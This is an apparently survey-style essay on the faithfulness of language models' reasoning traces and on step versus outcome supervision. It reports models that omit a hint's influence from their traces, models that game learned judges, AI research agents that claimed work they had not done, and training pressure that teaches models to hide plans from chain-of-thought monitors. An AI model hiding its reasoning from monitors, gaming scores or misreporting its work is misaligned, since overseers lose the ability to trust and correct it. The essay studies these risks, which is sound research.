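The simplest test is to delete one step and have the model answer again. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran this test on 16 models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* and found large differences between them. On school mathematics, deleting a step changed the answer 87.5% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini but only 3.6% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2. On 486 medical questions, deleting any single step changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time.

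A low figure does not mean that the trace is useless. A physician who lost any one of the expert's three reasons for diagnosing an embolism might well reach the same diagnosis from the other two. Similarly, if a trace contains two routes to the answer and either is sufficient, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact, and the answer never changes. This contradicts Basu and Chakraborty's argument that the redundancy would have to be absurd because, by their formula, a model whose answer changes after 0.1% of deletions would need at least 1,000 separate routes.

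In one of their own results, Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps and 2% when it answered directly, yet deleting a single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The model clearly needed to write something, but almost no single step was necessary.

Jia and Mu take a correct solution, change one step (a 2 to a 7, for example), delete everything after it and have the model continue in the same turn. If they asked for the answer in a new turn, the model could solve the problem again from the question. The model may ignore the change, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu count a step as influential only if the answer is wrong, so the test misses cases in which the model read the altered step and rejected it.

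Editing the text can also exaggerate a step's influence, because the edited trace no longer agrees with the problem and the model may be reacting to the inconsistency. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) therefore compares text edits with changes inside the network. Its puzzles are chains of made-up facts, like "the keeper of Blick is Dorn" and "the rival of Dorn is Fesk", and the model writes down each link before it answers. As the model processes one written link, the researchers replace the model's activations (the numbers the network computes for each token) with activations from a run in which that link named someone else. The written text stays the same. If the link matters, the answer should switch to the name that the replacement implies.

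Qwen3-4B, a small model, switched its answer to the predicted name in 76.9% of cases. Replacing activations at a random position caused this switch in 11.3% of cases, and replacing them at the original fact in the problem caused it in 83%, which is probably close to the most the method could show. These written steps carried most of the information that reached the answer.

Editing the text of the same steps switched the answer in 88.2% of cases, so this easier test overestimated the steps' influence. The overestimate was 20.2 percentage points on the shortest chains and 6.6 on the longest. A model solving lookup puzzles has little to do except copy each link, so the result may not carry over to mathematics or medicine.

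### Adding a hint

Another test adds a known influence to the prompt and checks whether the model acknowledges its effect. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example about a culture once known as the temple-mound builders. Asked normally, a model picks the correct answer, "Mississippian". Chua and Evans then add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam". If the model switches to "Hohokam", a judge reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges that the professor's opinion affected the answer, rather than just repeating the opinion.

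DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of such cases. DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable training in reasoning, did so in 7%. The rate depended heavily on the hint. When a black square marked the suggested option, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it 25% of the time. When the user replied that the first answer seemed wrong and asked if the model was sure, every model's rate was close to zero.

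The models that stayed silent resemble the people in Maier's experiment, who solved the problem after seeing a cord move but did not mention it. In both cases, the explanation leaves out a cause. The written steps may still have affected the model's answer, since the professor's opinion could have changed the answer by changing the steps. Chua and Evans also caution that their tasks are artificial and that acknowledging hints is only one aspect of faithfulness.

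### Resampling from each point

Researchers can also leave the trace unchanged and measure when the model settles on its answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The average includes tasks such as choosing which software tool to use, where answers almost never changed, so it would be higher on harder material.

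Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps more finely. Let $s_t$ be the problem together with everything the model wrote before step $a_t$. The value $V(s_t)$ is the probability that a new continuation from $s_t$ ends in the answer the model originally gave, and $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the same probability once the step is in place. The step's advantage is the difference:

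$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so Du and colleagues estimated them by having the model write 50 new continuations from each point in the trace and counting how many reached the original answer.

In one trace, where the model solved a competition geometry problem correctly, two similar-looking self-checks had different effects on its chance of reaching the right answer. The earlier one, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", did not change that chance. The later one was "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The model had given one coordinate the wrong sign, and this step raised its chance of success from about 52% (roughly 26 out of 50) to about 94% (47 out of 50), an advantage of 0.42.

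Fifty continuations are too few to detect small effects. When the true probability is near 50%, chance alone often moves the difference between two such estimates by 0.1. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts over many neighbouring steps, and called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that it had changed the value by more than 0.1. In one small model, 1.8% of steps met this criterion.

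They then tested whether a judge could find the consequential steps by reading. They scored judges by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the steps and about 0.02 for random guessing on this data. Even a perfect judge would score below 1, because the labels come from noisy estimates. They estimated a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, by using half of the continuations to predict the labels given by the other half. These predictions scored roughly 0.5 to 0.65. The best off-the-shelf judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reached only a ninth of the ceiling on the main test problems and a sixth on problems from a different competition.

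Training judges for the task helped, but mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. The trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 on those, about half the ceiling, compared with 0.065 to 0.10 on responses that ended in the right answer. Responses with wrong answers may be easier to judge because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer. Du and colleagues tested only models as judges, but an expert reading a correct solution would probably also struggle to say which steps the model had depended on.

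Advantage also has a limitation, because a step can have zero advantage even though an error in it could make the answer wrong. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a logical expression. A strong model may work out one part of the expression correctly on every attempt, so writing that part down does not change its chance of success. The same step can therefore appear unimportant when it is resampled but important when it is altered.

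Du and colleagues also combined resampling with a hint, on 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly. Without the hint, 58% of a small model's responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. In most of the hinted responses, no step had much effect on the answer, including any that mentioned the hint. A model can therefore mention a hint in a trace that has little effect on its answer.

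### Training on traces from the wrong problem

The tests so far intervene on a finished model. Two related groups of researchers instead changed the training material, pairing each problem with the reasoning for a different one. This goes further than Chandra and colleagues did, who used flawed solutions to the right problem.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The expert was A\*, a search algorithm that always explores the square with the lowest sum of distance travelled so far and estimated distance left. Each training example listed the squares that A\* opened as candidates and those it closed after exploring them, with both distances for each, and then gave the path as the answer. A program could replay a model's trace and reject it if, for instance, it included a move through a wall or closed a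 square that had never been opened.

For the corrupted set, the researchers kept each maze paired with its correct path but shuffled the traces among the mazes. The table shows the share of correct paths on mazes of the type used in training and on "Drunkard" mazes. No model had trained on Drunkard mazes, which are cave-like layouts made by a random walk.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Same type of maze | Drunkard mazes |
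|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did better than the models trained on correct traces in every row of this comparison. Further training with GRPO, which rewarded correct paths, raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces of mazes with randomly placed walls from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on mazes without loops improved without losing validity on familiar mazes.

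Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace can help without having a meaning that people can interpret, though they do not claim that traces can never have one. It is unclear why irrelevant traces help so much. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as they swapped more, which suggests that a consistent format matters.

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the experiment with artificial arithmetic problems. One of them says that each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is a part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so the correct trace goes:

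1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

A program checks that the trace defines every quantity before using it, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity asked for. If step 4 used the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands, the trace would be invalid, even though both numbers are 21 and the answer would still be 14. The program does not check which operation a step uses, so it occasionally passes a trace that leads to a wrong answer.

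The table shows accuracy for models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. In the "shuffled" rows, the tokens in the first part of every training trace are scrambled and the rest is intact.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
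| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, although none of its traces was valid. The model that wrote no trace did better, at 87.6%, so the resemblance to the maze result is superficial. Most of the familiar problems were short enough to solve without a trace. On problems with 15 operations, the swapped model got only 20% right, and on longer ones it did about as well as a program that always answers zero, which is right about 15% of the time. Swapped traces didn't help at any length, and the models needed relevant traces to solve long problems.

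The shuffled traces are better evidence that a trace can be useful without being valid. With 30% of sentences shuffled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without traces, although no trace passed the check. But the check is strict, and these traces still keep much of what a reader would need, because the shuffled sentences contain the right names and numbers and the rest are a normal derivation.

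Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the unfamiliar mazes have different layouts but the same size, whereas a longer arithmetic problem needs more calculations in sequence. It may also matter that the answer to a maze is a long list of moves, some of which the model can work out as it writes, while the answer to an arithmetic problem is a single number.

On the 23-operation problems, the model trained only on correct traces gave 750 correct answers with invalid traces. In 234 of these, the model used a wrong quantity but got the same value, and in another 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the mistake. Such accidents are common when every number lies between 0 and 22, and would be rarer in ordinary arithmetic. In 352 cases the program could not parse the trace at all.

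The correct training traces include only the quantities that the question requires, as a good teacher's solution would, and the model's traces do too. To test whether the model was choosing what to calculate, the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. On 20-operation problems, the share of correct answers with unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in a version with more irrelevant facts it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. If the question about manatees asks only for the salivary glands, for example, the model tends to work out the organs anyway. Some of its apparent selectivity therefore came from how the training questions were posed.

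Puduppully and colleagues caution that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network, and they did not measure causal faithfulness. Their models are small and trained only on artificial problems, so they do not think the results extend directly to the most capable systems.

### Right answers after broken derivations

Larger models also produce correct answers that their traces do not support. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such cases from a 4-billion-weight model, trained on mathematics with outcome supervision, into six types. Examples include assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral, and declaring a general rule after testing a few numbers. In a "miracle step", the derivation breaks down and the correct result then appears without justification. In one case, the model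 tries two pairs of functions that fail, then tries the correct pair without saying why it chose it.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised some answers, so they made it answer without reasoning and checked its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct one for 83% of the problems on which it had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems on which it had reached the right answer through other kinds of faulty reasoning. Lucky guessing is unlikely to explain this, because one of the competitions allows any whole number from 0 to 999 and another allows formulas. However, the model might be estimating answers from the question instead of remembering them, and Mang and colleagues accept that the link with memorisation is only a correlation. In either case, the model can often reach the answer without the derivation, and outcome supervision rewards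 it for doing so.

They then replaced the outcome reward with a score from a "rubric reward model". Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each training problem, with criteria aimed at the faults they had found, and they trained a small model to score whole solutions from 0 to 10 using these schemes. The schemes accept any sound method, so the reward favours valid reasoning over reasoning that matches a particular solution.

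Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. But errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the model wrote longer solutions with more chances for mistakes.

Mang and colleagues also used Gemini to classify solutions as sound or unsound. They found that its classifications agreed well with those of human experts and showed no bias towards the newly trained model. They could not separate the benefit of the marking schemes from that of learning from a much stronger model. They also did not repeat the 64-answer test after training, at least in their main results, so the model may still recall answers and have learned only to write better derivations for them. Better derivations would make the traces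 more valid without making them causally faithful.

### When the task needs the written steps

Defenders of reasoning traces reply that many of these failures occur when the model doesn't need a trace. A language model does a limited amount of sequential computation for each token. If a problem requires a longer chain of calculations, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text should affect the answer. Puduppully and colleagues cite a related finding by Emmons and others that models struggle to evade a monitor on tasks that require written reasoning.

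Jia and Mu's experiment with altered steps provides evidence for this. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B on school mathematics (GSM8K), a broad knowledge test (MMLU) and a collection of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Test | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

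All the altered solutions were originally correct, so the model's usual mistakes alone don't explain the last column. The tests differ in the kind of alteration as well as in difficulty, because Jia and Mu at first changed numbers or operations in GSM8K and arguments in the other two. They therefore tried the missing combinations. Changing the arguments in GSM8K still produced only 6.5% wrong answers, while changing the numbers in hard arithmetic problems produced 64.5%. So difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of alteration.

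The exact figures are uncertain. When two people checked a sample, they reclassified 40% of one group of BIG-Bench Hard responses from following the altered step to ignoring it. If that share applied to all such responses, the rate of following the altered step on BIG-Bench Hard would drop to about 25%, barely above the rate on MMLU. The pattern was also weaker in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which followed fewer of the planted errors. And a model may follow a false step on a hard problem because it can't tell that the step is false. This shows that the trace influenced the answer, but not that the model needed it.

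Irrelevant traces became harmful on longer arithmetic problems, which also supports the reply. The results on the lookup puzzles support it less. Qwen3-4B depended on its written links about equally in short and long chains. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended on them less as the chains grew, and the rate fell from 68.4% to 29.7%, even though longer chains should make written steps more necessary.

On balance, the reply seems right that traces influence the answer, at least for models good enough to use them. But a trace the model needs may still give the reader a wrong or garbled derivation. The model trained on partly shuffled traces needed its own traces for 15-operation problems, and every one of them failed the check.

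Many diagnoses don't require a long chain of inferences. A model may recognise a typical embolism immediately, much as an experienced physician would, and then write the explanation. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, deleting a step changed o4-mini's answer 24% of the time on medical questions, compared with 74–88% on five other kinds of task. They suggest that this is because its medical traces were short. Redundancy between findings could also explain the difference.

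### What a high fidelity score supports

If a model reproduces nine-tenths of the reasons that experts give for their diagnoses, a physician could reasonably use its traces as a list of points to check against a patient's record. If an expert's argument is sound and the model repeats all of it for the same patient, including the conclusion, the model's trace is sound too. Repeating only the reasons does not guarantee a sound trace, since model B repeated every reason and still diagnosed pneumonia.

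The score would not justify telling a patient that the model chose the diagnosis for those reasons, and it is weak evidence that the model would change its diagnosis if the reasons no longer applied. To test whether it would, researchers would have to edit the patient's record, as Shen and colleagues did with their guideline cases, and compare the model's new diagnosis with an expert's.

Editing the patient's record and editing the trace can give different results. When the record is edited, one model might revise its diagnosis whenever the expert would, but keep it when only the trace is edited. Its trace would correctly identify the evidence it relied on, even though writing the trace did not produce the answer. Another model's diagnosis might change with every edit to its trace but not with changes to the record. Its trace would be causally faithful, but the first model would be much safer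 for a physician to rely on.

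## The argument for preferring expert reasoning to accuracy

Recording an expert's reasoning takes more time than recording an answer, and training on that reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasons a model writes are the ones that produce its answers. An influential argument for training on expert reasoning anyway comes from AI safety. In their 2022 essay for Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that people often trust a plan because they understand it, not because they have seen similar plans succeed. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and how it would unfold.

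The essay's argument for training AI systems in the same spirit comes down to four premises:

1. Many important tasks offer no outcome to train on, or none that arrives in time.
2. Where developers can score outcomes, a capable enough system will find ways to score well without doing the task well.
3. People can check steps that they understand.
4. Supervising the steps costs little enough capability that developers can accept the loss.

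If all four premises hold, developers should supervise a model's reasoning steps on important tasks. They could train the model to copy an expert's steps or have a judge score the model's own steps, but some of the evidence supports only one of these methods.

### Tasks with no outcome to train on

Ought's examples include forecasting the effects of a vaccine over decades, choosing policies and doing theoretical research. Nobody can grade a thirty-year forecast until the thirty years have passed, whereas a company learns within minutes whether a video kept someone watching. Ought worries that outcome supervision will therefore improve AI fastest at persuasion and entertainment, and slowest at the planning that society needs to manage AI well.

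Two possible substitutes for the eventual outcome do little to weaken the premise. A developer could use a measure such as a panel's grade for the finished forecast, but the panel doesn't know what will happen either, so it can only grade the reasoning. A developer could also train on questions that resolve within a month and hope that the skill carries over to longer periods.

A more serious difficulty is that, without outcomes, nobody can check whether the expert's reasoning works. Physicians often learn whether a diagnosis was right and can correct their methods. A person who makes thirty-year forecasts gets almost no such feedback, and a model that copies this person's reasoning may copy confident mistakes. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Ought's follow-up study, distinguishes between supervisors who know the right answer and those who can only judge whether the reasoning is logical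 and consistent. The developers always had the right answer in its experiments, so they did not test the situation that motivates the argument, where no right answer is available.

### Gaming the score

Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they score results using a substitute. Ought argues that such substitutes don't fully separate good results from results that only seem good. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' satisfaction, which might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

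Supervising individual actions could keep training from rewarding an assistant for changing a user's taste. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recommending music that suits the user's taste earns ratings of 6 today and 6 next month, while recommending music that gradually makes the user less demanding earns 5 today and 9 next month. Training on total satisfaction favours the second option, by 14 to 12. If a person instead rates each recommendation on its merits when the assistant makes it, the first option wins by 6 to 5, although the assistant could still change the user's taste.

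This protection depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit. In one of their methods, Uesato and colleagues treat each step separately. The model writes 96 candidates for the next step, a judge picks the best, and the model continues from there. But if a developer adds up the step scores and uses the total as the reward in GRPO, an early step can again earn credit for its effect on later scores.

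Step judges also have weaknesses. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on a learned judge's scores can exploit its systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly notes that a learned step judge brings back the opportunities for gaming that automatic answer checks had removed. Fine-tuning on expert text avoids this problem because the target is fixed and no output can score higher than the expert's own text, although the model may learn the expert's style instead of the medicine. The protection against gaming disappears when a learned critic decides what counts as resembling the expert, as in R-AIRL.

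Some outcome scores are also very hard to game. Mathematicians use the programming language Lean to write proofs that a computer can check. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a worry that arose this year that AI agents might exploit bugs in the checking software instead of proving what they were asked to prove. He had not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he built a formally verified checker, which makes such a bug far less likely. The premise about gaming is therefore weak for formal proofs and much stronger for a measure like user satisfaction.

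### Whether people can check the steps

To check a step, someone has to understand the task. Uesato and colleagues point out that a developer can score a finished computer chip layout by measuring its area and power consumption, but needs detailed knowledge of chip design to score each decision along the way. They conclude that step supervision will remain competitive in general only if people come to understand more than they do now, perhaps with help from AI.

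Someone may also understand every step a system takes without understanding the whole. One reader of Ought's essay objected that a system trained for a known outcome in a known environment can be easier to predict than thousands of lines of hand-written code. The objection has some force for plans, where harmless-looking decisions can add up to a harmful result, but less for a chain of deductions, where checking each step is enough to establish the conclusion.

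The steps that people check must also be the ones that lead to the answer. *Iterated Decomposition* concedes that, when a model writes its reasoning before answering, nobody can verify that the reasoning was causally necessary. Ought's preferred designs reduce this problem by dividing the work between separate networks. For a research question, one network might write search queries, another might select passages from the results, and a third might summarise them. The third receives only what the others pass on, although its weights may also hold relevant knowledge. A single language model trained on expert solutions has access to the whole problem at every step, so it can more easily reach an answer without relying on the steps it writes. Ought's argument therefore supports systems built from separate parts better than it supports fine-tuning one model on expert traces.

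### What supervising the steps costs

Ought concedes that a developer can almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system for that measure. It also notes that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. One reader doubted that developers would resist the same pressure in future. It is therefore important to know how much accuracy developers lose by training on expert reasoning instead, and the early measurements of this come from mathematics.

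In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems. The model answered each question 96 times, and they chose a response by majority vote or with a trained judge. One kind of judge was trained to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, and the other was trained on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

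| Training | How responses were chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Outcome-trained judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Outcome-trained judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Copying human solutions | Step-trained judge | 14.1% | 3.5% |
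| Outcome-trained judge's scores | Outcome-trained judge | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Copying, then outcome-trained judge's scores | Outcome-trained judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Copying, then step-trained judge's scores | Step-trained judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training a model to copy human solutions reduced faulty steps without lowering accuracy, and it also improved the selection of questions to leave unanswered. When the judge could decline 30% of the questions, wrong answers fell about fivefold for the model trained to copy human solutions and threefold for the one trained on final answers.

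The sixth row complicates the case for expert steps, because that model was given only five worked solutions and its judge was trained only on final answers. The judge's predictions still matched people's labels for individual steps more often (85%) than they matched the final-answer labels used to train it (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a network than working out the answer. They conclude that a low rate of faulty steps requires either step supervision or a judge that has learned to imitate it.

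They also warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. But if manipulating a customer improves the outcome, a judge trained on outcomes may learn to approve of manipulation. The figures for faulty steps are also rough. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both raters have to agree on a mistake, and rises to 22.8% if one is enough.

In 2023, OpenAI reported a clearer advantage for step supervision in competition mathematics. Lightman and colleagues used a judge trained with step supervision to choose among many solutions to each of 500 problems, and 78.2% of the chosen solutions had the right answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics examinations, the same judge chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

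The two judges had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They trained both kinds of judge on the same solutions and used their large judge in place of human labellers. Step labels still worked better, partly because final-answer labels mark a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), described this as a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up to make a system safer, so a negative one means the safer method also performs better. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. The announcement also credited the method with directly training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, but the study did not test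 this because its judge only chose among finished solutions.

**A theoretical comparison, 2025.** Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether learning from outcomes inherently takes more data. In their setting, every step has a true reward $r^*$, and the outcome is the sum over all $H$ steps:

$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^*(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $s_h$ is the situation before step $h$, and $a_h$ is the step taken. If the data contain enough different combinations of steps, the totals determine the value of each step. Suppose steps A and B together earn 0.5, B and C earn 0.7, and A and C earn 0.6. Then A is worth 0.2, B 0.3 and C 0.4, although nobody scored them separately.

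The theorem extends this idea to noisy estimates from limited data. A learner considers a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible scoring rules and picks the rule $\hat r$ that best fits the totals in $n$ examples. For any way of behaving $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true average reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average that the learned rule predicts. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

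where the symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. $C$ measures how well the data cover the behaviour. It is 10 if some step, in some situation, is ten times as common under $\pi$ as in the data, and no step exceeds that ratio. The theorem also assumes that the true scoring rule is in $\mathcal{R}$. Under these conditions, outcome supervision is no harder than step supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. Those factors can still be large. By this bound, going from 10 steps to 40 multiplies the number of examples needed for the same precision by 64.

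Coverage is a hard condition for a language model to meet. If the situation includes everything the model has written so far, the final step and its situation together make up the entire trace. $C$ then compares the probabilities of whole traces and can be enormous. Standard guarantees for step supervision rely on the same quantity, so the comparison between the two methods still holds, but neither method's guarantee is of much practical use.

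The theorem also leaves out Ought's main concern. It defines the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards, so any flaw that matters lowers the total. A check of the final answer can miss such flaws. In the embolism case, model A's false generalisation and model C's sound argument both earn 1. Jia and colleagues show that, in principle, a developer who only wants what the outcome measures may not need step labels. Their result doesn't help if the outcome measure misses something the developer wants, and it doesn't cover whether anyone can understand the steps.

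They also prove that a developer who can check answers and generate new continuations can reward individual steps by their advantage, which is the change in the expected outcome that a step causes. These rewards also come from the outcome, so a false step that makes the right answer more likely would earn a positive reward.

### Going beyond the experts

DeepSeek objected that a model trained to copy human reasoning can't do better than its examples. Such a limit would rule out results that go beyond existing experts' work, such as a recent proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026, having found it with Anthropic's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about a function closely connected with prime numbers, and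 no expert's proof of it existed for a model to copy.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement was the right one and that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement. They then ran the proof through several independent checkers. No readable version exists. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge called his attempt an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026).

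Alpöge spent months guiding the work, so the proof doesn't show what outcome supervision can achieve on its own. Torres contrasts it with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's guidance, but neither case isolates the effect of the training method.

A Lean checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so the Riemann proof has both a right answer and sound reasoning. It does not reproduce any expert's solution, and it does not yet have an explanation that people can follow. The ceiling is therefore an objection to copying experts, not to judging steps for correctness. The proof also shows that people can have good reason to trust steps that nobody understands if a program can check them.

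Defenders of expert reasoning can reply that few tasks have anything like a Lean checker. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but base their view of open-ended tasks partly on *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In that evaluation, AI agents wrote papers on two research topics, and an author of the human paper on each topic reviewed the result. The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

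Two papers are a small sample, but a larger test gave a similar result. For the benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories contributed unpublished research directions and listed conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

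The lack of an answer key can't fully explain these failures. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one published by human researchers. Success was measurable, yet the models' best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain. Long projects may be difficult for other reasons, such as the need to choose promising ideas before testing them.

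These evaluations show that current models have not reached expert level on such tasks, so a ceiling at that level would not hold them back. The evaluations don't show that training on expert reasoning would help. To find out, a developer could train one model on scientists' records of how they chose and abandoned ideas and another on finished papers alone, then have the same reviewers assess both.

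### Pressure on the written reasoning

Developers can read a model's reasoning trace for signs of misbehaviour, and researchers call a trace monitorable if it reveals them. Rewarding a trace for how it looks can make it less monitorable. If a model gets less reward when its trace reveals a bad plan, it may learn to leave the plan out of the trace while still following it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Baker and others on this kind of pressure from monitors, and presents rewards that fail to capture what the developer wants as another cause of less revealing traces. It also lists ways the problem can arise by accident. For example, the trace can leak into the text that a grader sees, or training on the final output can also change the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

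Copying experts might seem safer than penalising bad thoughts, since it tells the model what to write as well as what to avoid. An invented example suggests that the difference is smaller than it looks. Suppose a model recognises embolisms by a shortcut and always gets the right diagnosis, which earns 1 point. It might admit to the shortcut, give no reasons, or write the expert's three reasons even though they played no part in its decision. One developer deducts a point for any mention of the shortcut, while another adds a point for the expert's reasons. GRPO then gives the three traces these $A_i$ values:

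| Trace | Penalty for the shortcut | Bonus for the expert's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Admits to the shortcut | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| Gives no reasons | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Gives the expert's reasons | +0.71 | +1.41 |

Both rewards make the honest trace less probable. The penalty does not distinguish between silence and a misleading explanation, but the bonus favours the latter.

Fine-tuning on expert text carries a milder form of this risk. It doesn't reward the model for reaching an answer by a shortcut, so it creates no direct incentive to hide one. But polished expert solutions rarely include sentences like "I'm guessing", and training on them makes such sentences less likely, even when they would be true of the model. Developers could reduce the risk by using records in which experts include their doubts and false starts. They could also leave part of the model's reasoning unscored, as SRL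 does with its monologue.

Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats monitorability as a training objective, and *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards a model for disclosing what influenced it. The latter adds an influence to the prompt, then runs two checks. A judge that sees only the answer checks whether it matches the target outcome. A monitor that sees only the trace checks whether it openly cites the influence and commits to that outcome. The reward is 4 if both checks pass, −2 if only one passes, and 0 if neither does.

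Used alone, this reward can discourage the model from ignoring a misleading hint. Suppose one response follows the hint and says so, another follows it without saying so, and two ignore it. Their rewards are 4, −2, 0 and 0, and the $A_i$ values are +1.61, −1.15, −0.23 and −0.23. Training would make the model more open about the hint but also slightly less likely to ignore it. A developer would need another reward to keep the model from following bad hints.

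### Rewarding the answer and the steps together

A developer doesn't have to choose between accuracy and good reasoning. Kim and colleagues combine them in a method called verifiable process supervision, with the total reward

$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda R_{\text{reason}}$$

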